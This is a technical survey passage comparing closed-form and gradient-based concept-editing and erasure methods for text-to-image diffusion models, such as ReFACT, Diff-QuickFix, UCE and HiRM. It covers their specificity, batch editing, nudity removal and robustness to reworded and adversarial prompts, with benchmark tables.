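| TIME dataset | ReFACT | 65.4% | 70.9% | 86.3% |
| TIME dataset | EMCID | 88.7% | 80.5% | 70.3% |

On RoAD, ReFACT's efficacy falls from 93% to 39%. EMCID, which edits the same type of layer in the same encoder, reaches 85%, so the threshold isn't unreasonably strict. Many of ReFACT's successes in the original test were probably images that looked more like the target than before but didn't depict it.

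ReFACT's stopping rule may be partly responsible. The search stops when the target's share reaches 0.99. At that point the output is much closer to "Joe Biden" than to the contrastive texts, but it doesn't have to match "Joe Biden" exactly. In an example from Arad and colleagues, raising this cutoff made the president look more like Biden.

On the TIME dataset, TIME scores higher than ReFACT in efficacy and generalization under the new measure. This reversal is less convincing, because the threshold works badly for small changes. Without any edit, half the images for related prompts pass, presumably because a picture of red roses scores close to the threshold for "blue roses". Only 6% pass the forced choice, which is probably the better test here.

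ReFACT still has higher specificity than TIME on both datasets, whichever measure is used. With the threshold measure, it leads by 6 points on RoAD and 4 on the TIME dataset.

### Unrelated prompts that share the edited words

The choice of unrelated prompts matters even more than the measure. Gu and colleagues built CAKE, a dataset with 100 edits that assign roles to the wrong people, such as making Tim Cook the president of the United States. Its unrelated prompts are about things connected with the institution, such as "flag of the United States", instead of other people.

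| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.0% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| TIME | 3.5% | 12.7% | 85.8% |
| ReFACT | 33.7% | 42.5% | 31.2% |
| EMCID | 82.6% | 48.5% | 20.0% |

ReFACT's specificity is 31%, compared with 89% on RoAD under the same measure. This weakness is expected from the algebra. The prompt "flag of the United States" ends in the same word as the edited phrase, and the two keys evidently overlap too much, even in a middle layer. EMCID also takes its keys from the last subject token and scores even lower.

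TIME hardly changes anything on CAKE, so its 86% doesn't establish that denoiser-side edits are safer. But ReFACT's 95% on RoAD applies to neighbors like Prince Harry, whose names don't end in the same words as the edited phrase, so it is clearly not a general figure.

### Many edits in one encoder

Arad and colleagues tested repeated edits by applying 90 of them one after another to the same encoder. They alternated between the two datasets, tried three orders, and measured the results after every ten edits. Efficacy, generalization and specificity were only slightly lower than with single edits. Individual edits could still fail. One edit made carnations look like foxgloves, but the model went back to drawing other flowers once 20 edits were in place.

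Other tests showed larger losses. Gu and colleagues scored edits on RoAD by the geometric mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. ReFACT's score fell from 57 with single edits to 53 with batches of 10, 44 with batches of 50, and 37 with the whole dataset. Xiong and colleagues replaced 30 ImageNet classes with similar ones and found that ReFACT preserved the unedited classes but lost much of its success on the edited ones.

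The forced choice may account for much of the disagreement. If later edits pull an image partway back from Biden toward Trump, it still passes until it is closer to Trump. A threshold or a classifier's confidence shows the decline sooner. Xiong and colleagues also used similar classes, whose keys are more likely to overlap, so one edit should disturb another more. Ten edits seem fairly safe, but the evidence that 90 are safe is much weaker than the original test suggests.

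### Fine-tuning instead of a formula

Arad and colleagues also fine-tuned the same kind of matrix that ReFACT edits, using the same contrastive loss and a penalty on changes to the weights. After this fine-tuning changed the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced the tower without the couple. "A painting of the Tower of Pisa" lost its painted style, and the Colosseum and the Statue of Liberty also turned into the Eiffel Tower.

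The experiment was preliminary, and its only reported results are example images. Still, it suggests that ReFACT's specificity comes more from its insertion formula than from its choice of matrix. Fine-tuning can change the whole matrix in any way that lowers the loss, whereas the formula explicitly limits how much the edit affects ordinary text.

Orgad and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned the text encoder on TIME's objective. Fine-tuning took 10 minutes, compared with less than a second for TIME, and often produced incoherent images. In the best of seven settings, generalization was 58% and specificity 47%, while TIME reached 68% and 65% on the same eight validation edits.

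### Faces and unfamiliar people

When ReFACT adds glasses to a celebrity, the face sometimes becomes someone else's, and editing other layers barely helps. TIME preserves the face better.

The way each method sets its target may explain this. TIME copies the vector that the encoder gives the celebrity's name in a prompt that also mentions glasses, so much of the information about the face should carry over. ReFACT searches for a new value and checks only whether the end-of-sequence vector comes close enough to the target, a condition that many different faces might satisfy.

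The main scores can easily miss this failure. If the judge chooses between a celebrity and the same celebrity with glasses, it may well count a stranger with glasses as a success.

ReFACT also can't assign a role to a person the model has never seen, because the target has to be something the encoder already represents. To get around this, Arad and colleagues first used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model on a few photos of a person so that a new token refers to that person. They then used ReFACT to map "The President of the United States" to a phrase with that token. Their examples show the new person as president, but they did not test the combination at scale.

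### Diff-QuickFix

Basu and colleagues tested Diff-QuickFix on 15 concepts:

- **Styles:** Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann.
- **Objects:** cats, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, Snoopy and R2D2.
- **Facts:** the president and vice president of the United States, the British monarch, the president of Brazil, and the captain of England's Test cricket team.

In the tests on styles and objects, the edited models' CLIP scores with the old concept were comparable to those of ESD and Concept Ablation, two methods that fine-tune the denoiser. A ruined picture could also score low, but the example images mostly show sensible replacements, such as a generic robot for R2D2.

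For facts, they measured both the old and the new answer.

| CLIP score with | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated fact | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| New fact | 0.22 | 0.29 |

After the edit, the images match the new answer as well as they matched the old one before. This is better evidence than a removal score alone, because a ruined picture would not match the new fact. In the table, the right person scores about 0.28 and the wrong one about 0.22, so a drop of 0.06 can mean that the concept is gone. Not every fact had a clear old answer, however. For the cricket captain, the unedited model drew a random English cricketer.

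Removing all five styles and five objects at once gave scores similar to those of single edits. In a larger test, Basu and colleagues removed the styles of 50 artists together, and the average score with the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21, a large drop by the scale above. Later independent tests, covered in the next section, gave less favorable results for Diff-QuickFix.

### What the average over neighbors can hide

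To check for side effects, Basu and colleagues removed one of the ten styles and objects at a time, generated images of the other nine, and used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched their captions. The average score was essentially unchanged. For example, after they removed Van Gogh's style, the model could still imitate Monet's.

Most of these neighbors are easy to protect. Removing Van Gogh, for example, would be unlikely to damage Snoopy or R2D2. The hardest case is probably "grumpy cat" after removing "cat", because both phrases end in the same token and Diff-QuickFix edits the first layer. But if Grumpy Cat disappeared completely and its score fell from 0.28 to 0.22, the average over nine neighbors would fall by less than 0.007, which would be hard to notice.

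Scoring images against full captions may also miss damage. An image for "A painting of a river in the style of Monet" can match "painting" and "river" even if Monet's style has become weaker. Scoring each neighbor separately, against only the name of its style or object, would be more informative.

Basu and colleagues also ran this check only after single edits, although side effects should be greater after 50. The ridge formula adds up the keys of all the edited concepts, so the penalty restrains changes least along directions that many of them share. If the artists' keys share a component from phrases such as "in the style of", other artists could lose some of their style. The fall from 0.29 to 0.21 covers only the artists targeted for removal, so it doesn't measure this effect.

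## Side-by-side comparisons with edits to the denoiser

Whether a text-side edit protects other prompts better than a denoiser-side edit depends mainly on the concept. For a single style or object, Diff-QuickFix balances removal and protection better than the closed-form denoiser edits tested alongside it. For nudity, it damages ordinary images more than UCE does. For people and roles, ReFACT protects related concepts somewhat better than UCE, at least when their names end in a different word from the edited concept's name. But methods that edit the same network often differ more from each other than text-side edits differ from denoiser-side edits, so much of the difference probably comes from how a method protects other concepts and what it uses as a replacement.

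### Styles and objects

The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared Diff-QuickFix and their own method, HiRM, with ten others. They tested styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 51 styles, 20 objects and prompts such as "A Dogs image in Van Gogh style". They ran Diff-QuickFix and RECE themselves and used the results reported with the benchmark for UCE, ESD and SalUn. RECE builds on UCE by repeatedly searching for vectors that still produce the erased concept and removing them with further closed-form edits. SalUn fine-tunes the denoiser weights that most influence the concept.

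| Method | Edited part | Styles removed | Other styles retained | Objects removed | Other objects retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| RECE | Denoiser | 78.4% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 98.4% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 86.3% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 96.4% |

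Only Diff-QuickFix scores above 90% in every column of the table. UCE removes about as much but ruins many of the other styles and most of the other objects.

Editing the denoiser can't be the whole reason for UCE's losses, because RECE edits the same matrices and retains almost everything. RECE adds further edits to UCE's, so it should remove at least as much, yet it removes 20 percentage points less in the style test. The two sets of runs therefore probably used different settings, such as the strength of the edit or the replacement concept. Lee and colleagues cite another test, on ten objects and three painters, in which UCE retained 75.0% of the other concepts and RECE 71.7%. The UnlearnCanvas results are thus good evidence that a text-side edit can protect other concepts, but much weaker evidence that a denoiser-side edit can't protect them.

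UnlearnCanvas is also a fairly easy test for a text-side edit. By the algebra, an edit should do the most damage to concepts whose names end in the same word as the edited concept's, and no two of the 20 objects share a word. A few styles do, such as "Ink Art" and "Pop Art", but even if removing "Ink Art" destroyed "Pop Art", average retention over the other 50 styles would fall by only 2 points. So we can't infer much from the 93.9% about cases like the "flag of the United States", where ReFACT did badly.

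### Nudity

After removing nudity with each method, Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 images from everyday COCO captions. The FID in this test apparently measures distance from the unedited model's images, since that model has no FID.

| Method | Edited part | CLIP score | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | 0.315 | |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 0.289 | 6.96 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.306 | 9.77 |
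| RECE | Denoiser | 0.277 | 29.65 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.313 | 3.91 |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 0.293 | 11.33 |

Diff-QuickFix lowers the CLIP score nearly three times as much as UCE does. It also leaves nudity in more images, with 2.0% still containing it on I2P, a collection of 4,703 user prompts, compared with 0.9% for UCE. However, its FID is better than UCE's.

The two measures give different results because editing the text encoder leaves the denoiser's ability to draw intact, which keeps FID low, but can give the denoiser the wrong content to draw, which lowers the CLIP score. Similarly, in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) expected that their own text-side method would preserve image quality but might weaken the match with the prompt.

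The other results for nudity fit this explanation. Three methods in the test besides Diff-QuickFix have CLIP scores below 0.3, and all three edit the denoiser. Their FIDs are much higher, at 11.33 for SalUn, 12.32 for MACE and 29.65 for RECE. FID therefore tends to understate the damage from a text-side edit, and the CLIP score is the better measure for comparing text-side edits with denoiser edits.

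### Why nudity is harder for Diff-QuickFix

Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to nudity being an abstract concept. The encoder's first block mostly represents simple features that many concepts share, and changing those features enough to suppress nudity distorts other concepts too.

They support this with a variant of Diff-QuickFix that uses gradient descent to push the output of the first block's MLP toward random vectors for prompts that mention nudity. They tested it on 931 I2P prompts and 1,000 COCO captions.

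| Model | Images with nudity | CLIP score on COCO | LPIPS on COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 24.8% | 0.310 | |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.1% | 0.273 | 0.34 |
| Random directions in the first block | 0.75% | 0.187 | 0.60 |

The variant almost eliminates nudity but severely damages other images. Diff-QuickFix also does damage, lowering the unedited model's CLIP score by about 30% as much as the variant does.

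The choice of words could explain part of the damage. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same nine terms, including "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which also describe winter trees, brick walls and old furniture. In the first block, the word vectors contain little of the context needed to tell these meanings apart, while UCE works with vectors that have passed through all 12 blocks. An edit aimed at "naked" alone might do less harm, but it would probably miss more nudity.

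### HiRM: an early edit with a late target

HiRM changes only the encoder's first block but sets its target in the last one. For a prompt that names the concept, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - c\,g_t\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of token positions, $h_t$ is the last block's output at position $t$, $g_t$ is the target and $c$ is a scale factor. In practice, Lee and colleagues read $h_t$ from the last block's attention layer, which worked better than its MLP.

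HiRM has two versions. In HiRM-R, $g_t$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ is 500. In HiRM-S, $g_t$ is the output for a replacement concept and $c$ is 1. Nudity has no obvious replacement, so Lee and colleagues construct one. They subtract the vectors for a prompt such as "woman in the apartment" from those for "naked woman in the apartment", then subtract this difference from the vectors for a nudity prompt.

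HiRM finds its edited weights by gradient descent, because eleven non-linear blocks lie between those weights and the target, so no formula gives the best weights. It doesn't use a list of concepts to preserve. Comparing HiRM with Diff-QuickFix gives an idea of how much the closed-form restriction limits an edit.

| Test | Diff-QuickFix | HiRM-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Styles removed | 96.4% | 96.2% |
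| Other styles retained | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Objects removed | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Other objects retained | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| CLIP score on COCO after nudity removal | 0.289 | 0.306 |
| FID on COCO after nudity removal | 6.96 | 6.75 |

For styles and objects, the restriction does almost no harm. For nudity, HiRM-S avoids about two thirds of the loss in CLIP score and matches UCE. But HiRM also changes about 7 million weights, 12 times as many as Diff-QuickFix, which may help. Applying ReFACT in the first block could separate the two causes. If that also avoided the damage, the problem would be Diff-QuickFix's early target rather than its use of a formula.

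An ablation with HiRM-R gives the best support for Lee and colleagues' explanation. They trained the first block and used random vectors throughout, but varied the target layer (layers are numbered from 0 to 11).

| Layer with the target | Images with nudity | CLIP score on COCO (×100) | LPIPS on COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, MLP | 0.75% | 18.7 | 0.60 |
| 1, attention | 3.65% | 25.8 | 0.38 |
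| 3, attention | 3.76% | 27.5 | 0.34 |
| 9, attention | 4.40% | 30.1 | 0.26 |
| 11, attention | 2.47% | 30.1 | 0.24 |

The unedited model scores 31.0. A target in the last layer removes more nudity than one in layer 1 and does far less damage, although the same weights change in both cases, so editing the first block doesn't have to harm other images. An early target requires the edit to replace features that many concepts share at that point. With a late target, training can use any change to the first block that has the right effect in the last layer. However, a random vector of fixed length could disturb early layers much more if ordinary outputs are shorter there. Lee and colleagues varied the length from 300 to 700 with little effect, but that doesn't rule this out for the early layers.

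Even HiRM can do damage that tests on everyday captions don't detect. Lee and colleagues used HiRM to remove nudity from the encoder, then combined it with a denoiser from which SPEED, a closed-form method, had erased 50 celebrities. The CLIP score on COCO was 0.304, almost the same as with the edited encoder alone. But recognition of the celebrities who should have remained fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. They call this a marginal compromise, but a 9-point drop is substantial for people neither edit targeted.

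### Changing people, roles and attributes

ReFACT's original tests compared it only with TIME. Xiong and colleagues later repeated them with UCE, using the same forced choice between two captions.

| Dataset | Method | Edited part | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoAD | ReFACT | Text encoder | 92.9% | 86.4% | 96.4% |
| RoAD | EMCID | Text encoder | 94.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
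| RoAD | UCE | Denoiser | 78.2% | 69.3% | 92.1% |
| TIME dataset | ReFACT | Text encoder | 92.1% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| TIME dataset | EMCID | Text encoder | 81.6% | 81.0% | 73.3% |
| TIME dataset | UCE | Denoiser | 91.5% | 75.6% | 71.7% |

ReFACT's specificity is 4 and 7 points higher than UCE's on the two datasets. Its edits also carry over to more related prompts, so its higher specificity doesn't come merely from changing less. EMCID and UCE are about equally specific, although EMCID edits the same kind of matrix as ReFACT. The forced-choice test is lenient, and Xiong and colleagues didn't test UCE on unrelated prompts that end in the edited words, where ReFACT and EMCID are weakest.

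Small changes to many concepts seem to be safe in either the text encoder or the denoiser. When Xiong and colleagues edited 37 professions at once to balance gender, EMCID and UCE reduced the bias equally, and both left the CLIP score on COCO almost unchanged (26.60 for EMCID and 26.59 for UCE, compared with 26.62 before editing). Moving "doctor" toward "female doctor" requires a much smaller change than replacing one animal with another.

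### Hundreds of edits at once

To test larger numbers of edits, Xiong and colleagues built the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark (ICEB). They used ChatGPT to write prompts for ImageNet classes and kept a prompt only if a classifier assigned the image Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from it to the right class with more than 50% confidence. This left 3,300 prompts for 666 classes. They chose 300 classes to edit and replaced each with one of its five nearest neighbors among the other 366, as measured by CLIP's text vectors. The main measure of how well a method protects unedited classes is Holdout Delta, the average change in the classifier's confidence for those classes.

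EMCID edited all 300 classes with only minor damage to the others. After 30 edits, UCE and TIME no longer preserved the unedited classes, while ReFACT still did. By 50 edits, UCE had corrupted the model.

ICEB's second task is to correct names for which the model generates the wrong image. For example, the model generates the right bird from "junco" but not from "snowbird", another name for it. Xiong and colleagues corrected 140 such names at once and gave UCE a list of 200 ImageNet classes to preserve.

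| Model | Gain for the correct class | Holdout Delta | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | | 26.62 | 13.93 |
| EMCID | 0.345 | −0.145 | 26.24 | 15.00 |
| UCE | −0.076 | −0.746 | 12.71 | 138.42 |

UCE failed completely here, even with the list. EMCID's advantage may partly come from where it edits. UCE's matrices receive text vectors of 768 numbers, while EMCID's receive keys of 3,072 numbers, so EMCID has four times as many independent directions in which to store edits. It also spreads its changes over 11 layers. The advantage may also come from EMCID's formula, which protects the outputs for a large sample of ordinary captions, while UCE's list covered only 200 names. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

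UCE does less damage when removing artists' styles. Xiong and colleagues removed up to 1,000 artists and checked the styles of 500 others. With fewer than 100 removals, EMCID was only marginally better than UCE. Beyond 500 removals, EMCID was much better, and UCE had corrupted the model by then.

However, text-side edits don't necessarily handle many concepts well at once. Lee and colleagues trained a separate HiRM module for each of six styles, then averaged them. With the combined encoder, the model drew objects correctly 98.8% of the time but retained only 65.6% of the other styles.

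### Other tests that include both sides

Three more studies compare edits to the text encoder with edits to the denoiser, but all their text-encoder methods use gradient descent, so they don't test ReFACT or Diff-QuickFix. They can still show whether the text encoder is generally a safer place to edit.

Fuchi and Takagi erase a concept by training the text encoder to do worse on four images of it, which takes less than 10 seconds. After erasing the Eiffel Tower, they measured how well the model still drew the similar-looking Tokyo Tower.

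| Model | Edited part | CLIP score, Eiffel Tower | CLIP score, Tokyo Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | 0.256 | 0.283 |
| Fuchi and Takagi's method | Text encoder | 0.212 | 0.262 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.213 | 0.241 |
| SPM | Denoiser | 0.190 | 0.277 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.111 | 0.177 |

The text encoder edit and UCE reduced the score for the Eiffel Tower equally, but UCE lowered the score for the Tokyo Tower twice as much. SPM, which adds small trainable modules to the denoiser, did better than both, reducing the Eiffel Tower's score further and hardly affecting the Tokyo Tower's.

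*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder together with a second network, which is trained to distinguish prompts with the concept from similar prompts without it. The encoder is trained to prevent the second network from telling them apart, while a preservation loss keeps the vectors for prompts without the concept close to their original values. The paper tests the removal of two artists' styles and uses LPIPS to measure how much the images change, so a good method has a high LPIPS for the target style and a low one for other artists' styles.

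| Method | Edited part | Van Gogh (target) | Other artists | Kelly McKernan (target) | Other artists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEA | Text encoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| DES | Text encoder | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GLoCE | Denoiser | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

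UCE and GLoCE disturb other artists' styles least, but in most cases they also change the target less. TEA and AdvUnlearn, which edit the text encoder, change the targets about as much as ESD, which edits the denoiser. They disturb other artists' styles less than ESD when the target is Van Gogh but slightly more when it is McKernan, so neither side has a consistent advantage. GLoCE protects other styles well because it adds a module that acts only where the image features resemble the target, but this module makes generation about 20% slower.

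UCE's results here are very different from those on UnlearnCanvas, where it lost about 40% of the other styles. How well a method appears to protect neighboring concepts can depend on the test and its settings.

The pattern was similar when Farashah and colleagues removed up to ten celebrities. With TEA, recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. GLoCE kept that rate close to the original but left 5.2% of the removed celebrities recognizable.

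*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) compares the same methods across three types of concept. AdvUnlearn, the only method in this comparison that changes the text encoder, trains it against prompts designed to bring the concept back. RACE does something similar in the denoiser. The table shows how much the CLIP score on COCO captions drops from 31.36.

| Method | Edited part | Nudity | Van Gogh | Garbage truck |
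| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 3.13 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| RACE | Denoiser | 2.74 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

AdvUnlearn does at least seven times as much damage when it removes nudity as when it removes a style or an object. This resembles the reversal that Lee and colleagues found for Diff-QuickFix. But RACE does almost as much damage as AdvUnlearn when it removes nudity, so the cause may be adversarial training more than the text encoder. In Farashah and colleagues' nudity test, TEA lost 0.73 points, less than ESD's 0.90 but more than UCE's 0.17. So removing nudity through the text encoder is not always as harmful as it is with Diff-QuickFix, but no text-side method in these tests clearly protects ordinary prompts better than UCE.

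### The effect of preservation

None of these studies shows how much the choice of network matters, because none holds everything else fixed. Some instead keep the edit in the same place and change how the method protects other concepts.

Saha and colleagues' own method, PARSE, removes directions from the values in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. An optional step first subtracts from those directions any part shared with a list of concepts to keep. With the rest of the method unchanged, this step reduced the loss in CLIP score from 0.66 to 0.06 after removing nudity, from 0.11 to 0.01 after removing Van Gogh, and from 0.18 to 0.07 after removing the garbage truck. For nudity, then, this step can eliminate about 90% of the measured damage without changing where the edit is made.

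The list contains about 40,000 entries on average, far more than the number of independent directions in the values. Protecting all of them exactly would leave nothing to erase, so the step presumably protects only their main directions. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, use a much smaller list with a closed-form edit at the same place. They argue that earlier edits damage related concepts because they treat everything in the target's direction as specific to the target, including visual structure it shares with other concepts. Their method preserved related concepts better than earlier methods did.

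The same method can give very different results in different studies. Removing nudity with RECE lowered the CLIP score by 12% in Lee and colleagues' test but by only 1.4% in Saha and colleagues'. That difference is about twice the gap between Diff-QuickFix and UCE in Lee and colleagues' test. The nine target terms may be one reason, since RECE's repeated search could extend the erasure to many other meanings of those words.

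UCE has several settings that can cause such differences, including the list of concepts to preserve and the strength of an additional term. *Empty SPACE* describes this term, which helps to preserve everything else and ensures that the formula has a solution. A study that uses a short list or sets this term's strength low tests a less protective version of UCE.

Protection can also conflict with thorough removal when editing the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues retrained TEA to align only the words that name nudity, such as "nude", instead of every word in the prompt. The CLIP score on COCO rose from 30.65 to 30.88, compared with 31.51 for the unedited model, but the model became easier to attack because the encoder's attention layers spread information about the concept to other words, where the denoiser could still use it.

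### The effect of the replacement

The choice of replacement concept can make an edit look safer than it is. When Fuchi and Takagi used UCE to replace Monet's style with "impressionism", the images stayed close to the originals because Monet was an impressionist. Such an edit preserves other artists' styles largely because it changes very little. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", UCE produced views of the city instead of another tower. Their own method, which needs no replacement concept, produced towers of a different kind.

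An edit's results also depend on which tokens it covers. Zhang and colleagues found in their work on Double Projections that UCE removed golf balls and cassette players better when it edited every token of the name instead of only the last, even though it still edited the same part of the model.

ErasePro would suit a cleaner comparison because it already applies one formula to both the text encoder and the denoiser. Running it on each part separately, with the same replacement and the same protected concepts, would show how much the results depend on which part is edited.

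## Reworded and adversarial prompts

A user can try to bring a concept back after the edit by describing it in other words. Diff-QuickFix handles some descriptions and misspellings but misses others, and in tests on nudity it is easier to get around than UCE. But edits made to the same encoder by gradient descent have been much harder to get around, so the weakness seems to come more from the one-step formula than from editing the text encoder.

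### Descriptions, misspellings and titles

Basu and colleagues tried a few reworded prompts, including paraphrases from ChatGPT, after two separate edits.

| Edit | Prompt | Old concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Van Gogh" to "painting" | "A house in the style of tormented Dutch artist" | Gone |
| | "A house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear" | Gone |
| | "A painting of a house in the style of van gog" | Gone |
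| | "Starry night painting" | Still there |
| Eiffel Tower to Taj Mahal | Prompts about the scenery of Paris | Still there |

The evidence is only example images, so it doesn't give a failure rate. But the algebra explains the failure on "Starry night painting" well. The edit changes the first attention layer's output only where the input overlaps with the key for the name. If none of the prompt's inputs overlap with it, all later layers receive the same vectors as before the edit, and the denoiser generates the same image from the same noise. "Starry night painting" comes close to this case, because each input mixes the tokens up to its position, and the only token this prompt shares with "Van Gogh" is the start marker. The model must connect the title with the painter later, in blocks that the edit doesn't change or in the denoiser.

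The misspelling "van gog" is easier to catch because it keeps the word "van" and most of the letters of "Gogh", so its key probably overlaps with the original key.

The two descriptions are harder to explain, because they also share no words with "Van Gogh". Perhaps the model connects "Dutch artist with one ear" to Van Gogh only weakly, so a small disturbance is enough to remove his style, whereas a famous title evokes it strongly. Testing descriptions of other painters would show whether the edit affects only descriptions of Van Gogh or those of any artist.

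The edit fails on the Paris prompts for a different reason. The model has presumably learned that pictures of Paris often include the Eiffel Tower, even though "Paris" isn't another name for it. To keep the tower out of these pictures, an edit would have to change what the model draws for "Paris", which many users would consider damage.

Basu and colleagues expect that editing several phrases at once would handle cases like "Starry night painting". Xiong and colleagues did this with EMCID when they erased the painting's title as a separate concept. But the user has to think of every phrase in advance, and each one can have side effects. In Diff-QuickFix, for example, the key for "Starry Night" would come from "Night" in the first attention layer, where it would overlap with the key for any starry night sky.

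ReFACT takes its key from a middle block, where the representation of a description may have become more similar to that of the name. Its original tests provide little evidence about this. For "The Prince of Wales", for example, four of the five related prompts contain the edited phrase.

Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that closed-form denoiser edits have the same weakness when they identify a concept by its name. They used six short prompts naming a concept to build two classifiers, one based on text vectors and one on the outputs of the denoiser's cross-attention layers. On differently worded prompts for the same concepts, the cross-attention classifier recognized about five times as many as the text-vector classifier.

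### Attack success rates for nudity

An adversarial prompt is designed to bring back an erased concept. Lee and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested the edited models on three collections of such prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk has 142 prompts adapted to each edited model, MMA-Diffusion has 1,000 fixed prompts, and Ring-A-Bell has three fixed sets. The table shows the attack success rates, and for Ring-A-Bell it gives the range over the three sets.

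| Method | Edited part | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | 78.2% | 67.9% | 89.5–95.8% |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 53.5% | 21.2% | 4.2–6.3% |
| HiRM-S | Text encoder | 19.0% | 3.3% | 0–1.1% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 35.2% | 11.6% | 3.2–6.3% |
| RECE | Denoiser | 21.8% | 0.4% | 0–1.1% |

Diff-QuickFix is clearly weaker than UCE on UnlearnDiffAtk, where it failed on 76 of the 142 prompts compared with 50 for UCE, and on MMA-Diffusion, where it failed on 212 of the 1,000 prompts compared with 116. The two are practically equal on Ring-A-Bell. The Ring-A-Bell percentages are consistent with three sets of 95 prompts, which would mean that each method failed on 15 of 285.

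These rates depend on a small nudity detector, so Lee and colleagues also had a vision-language model rate the safety of the Ring-A-Bell images from 1 to 5. Diff-QuickFix, the text-side edit, averaged 4.54, slightly better than UCE's 4.33. However, the ratings also covered violence and other prohibited content.

UCE also removed more nudity on I2P's ordinary user prompts, so some of its advantage on the other two collections may have little to do with adversarial prompts.

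### Why the rates differ between studies

Attack success rates vary even more between studies than CLIP scores do. For AdvUnlearn, for example, *UnHype* (2026) reports a much lower UnlearnDiffAtk rate than Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvUnlearn. The table compares UnlearnDiffAtk rates after nudity removal. Moon and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the others used v1.4.

| Study | UCE | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
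| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 35.2% | 74.7% | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 79.6% | 73.2% | 21.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 99.2% | 95.8% | |
| *UnHype* | | | 3.4% |

The first two studies nearly agree on ESD and on SalUn (9.8% and 11.3%), so their tests are probably similar enough for rough comparisons. But their rates for UCE differ by 44 percentage points, which suggests that the two studies ran it with different settings. Lee and colleagues gave every method nine terms for nudity, and UCE would probably miss more prompts with fewer terms. If so, the choice of terms can change UCE's rate by more than the 18 points that separate it from Diff-QuickFix, and the 35.2% isn't a general figure for denoiser edits.

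### Training the encoder against adversarial prompts

AdvUnlearn repeats two steps. It first searches for an adversarial prompt $c^*$ that makes the current model draw the concept, then changes the weights so that this prompt no longer works. For the second step, Zhang and colleagues use the loss

$$\lVert \epsilon(c^*) - \epsilon_{\text{away}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \epsilon(\tilde{c}) - \epsilon_0(\tilde{c}) \rVert^2,$$

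where $\epsilon$ is the noise predicted by the model in training and $\epsilon_0$ is the noise predicted by the original model. The target in the first term comes from ESD:

$$\epsilon_{\text{away}} = \epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\,(\epsilon_0(c^*) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)).$$

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a negative scale, so it steers the image away from the concept. The second term preserves the model's predictions for ordinary prompts $\tilde{c}$, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. Zhang and colleagues draw these from a list of 243 prompts.

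They applied the same training to each network to find out which was the better place for it.

| Method | Trained part | Attack success rate | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

ESD in the text encoder has the lowest attack success rate, but its FID of 59 means the edit badly damaged the model's images in general. Comparing the two versions of AdvUnlearn is more informative because their FIDs are almost the same. Attacks succeed three times as often when the training changes the denoiser rather than the text encoder.

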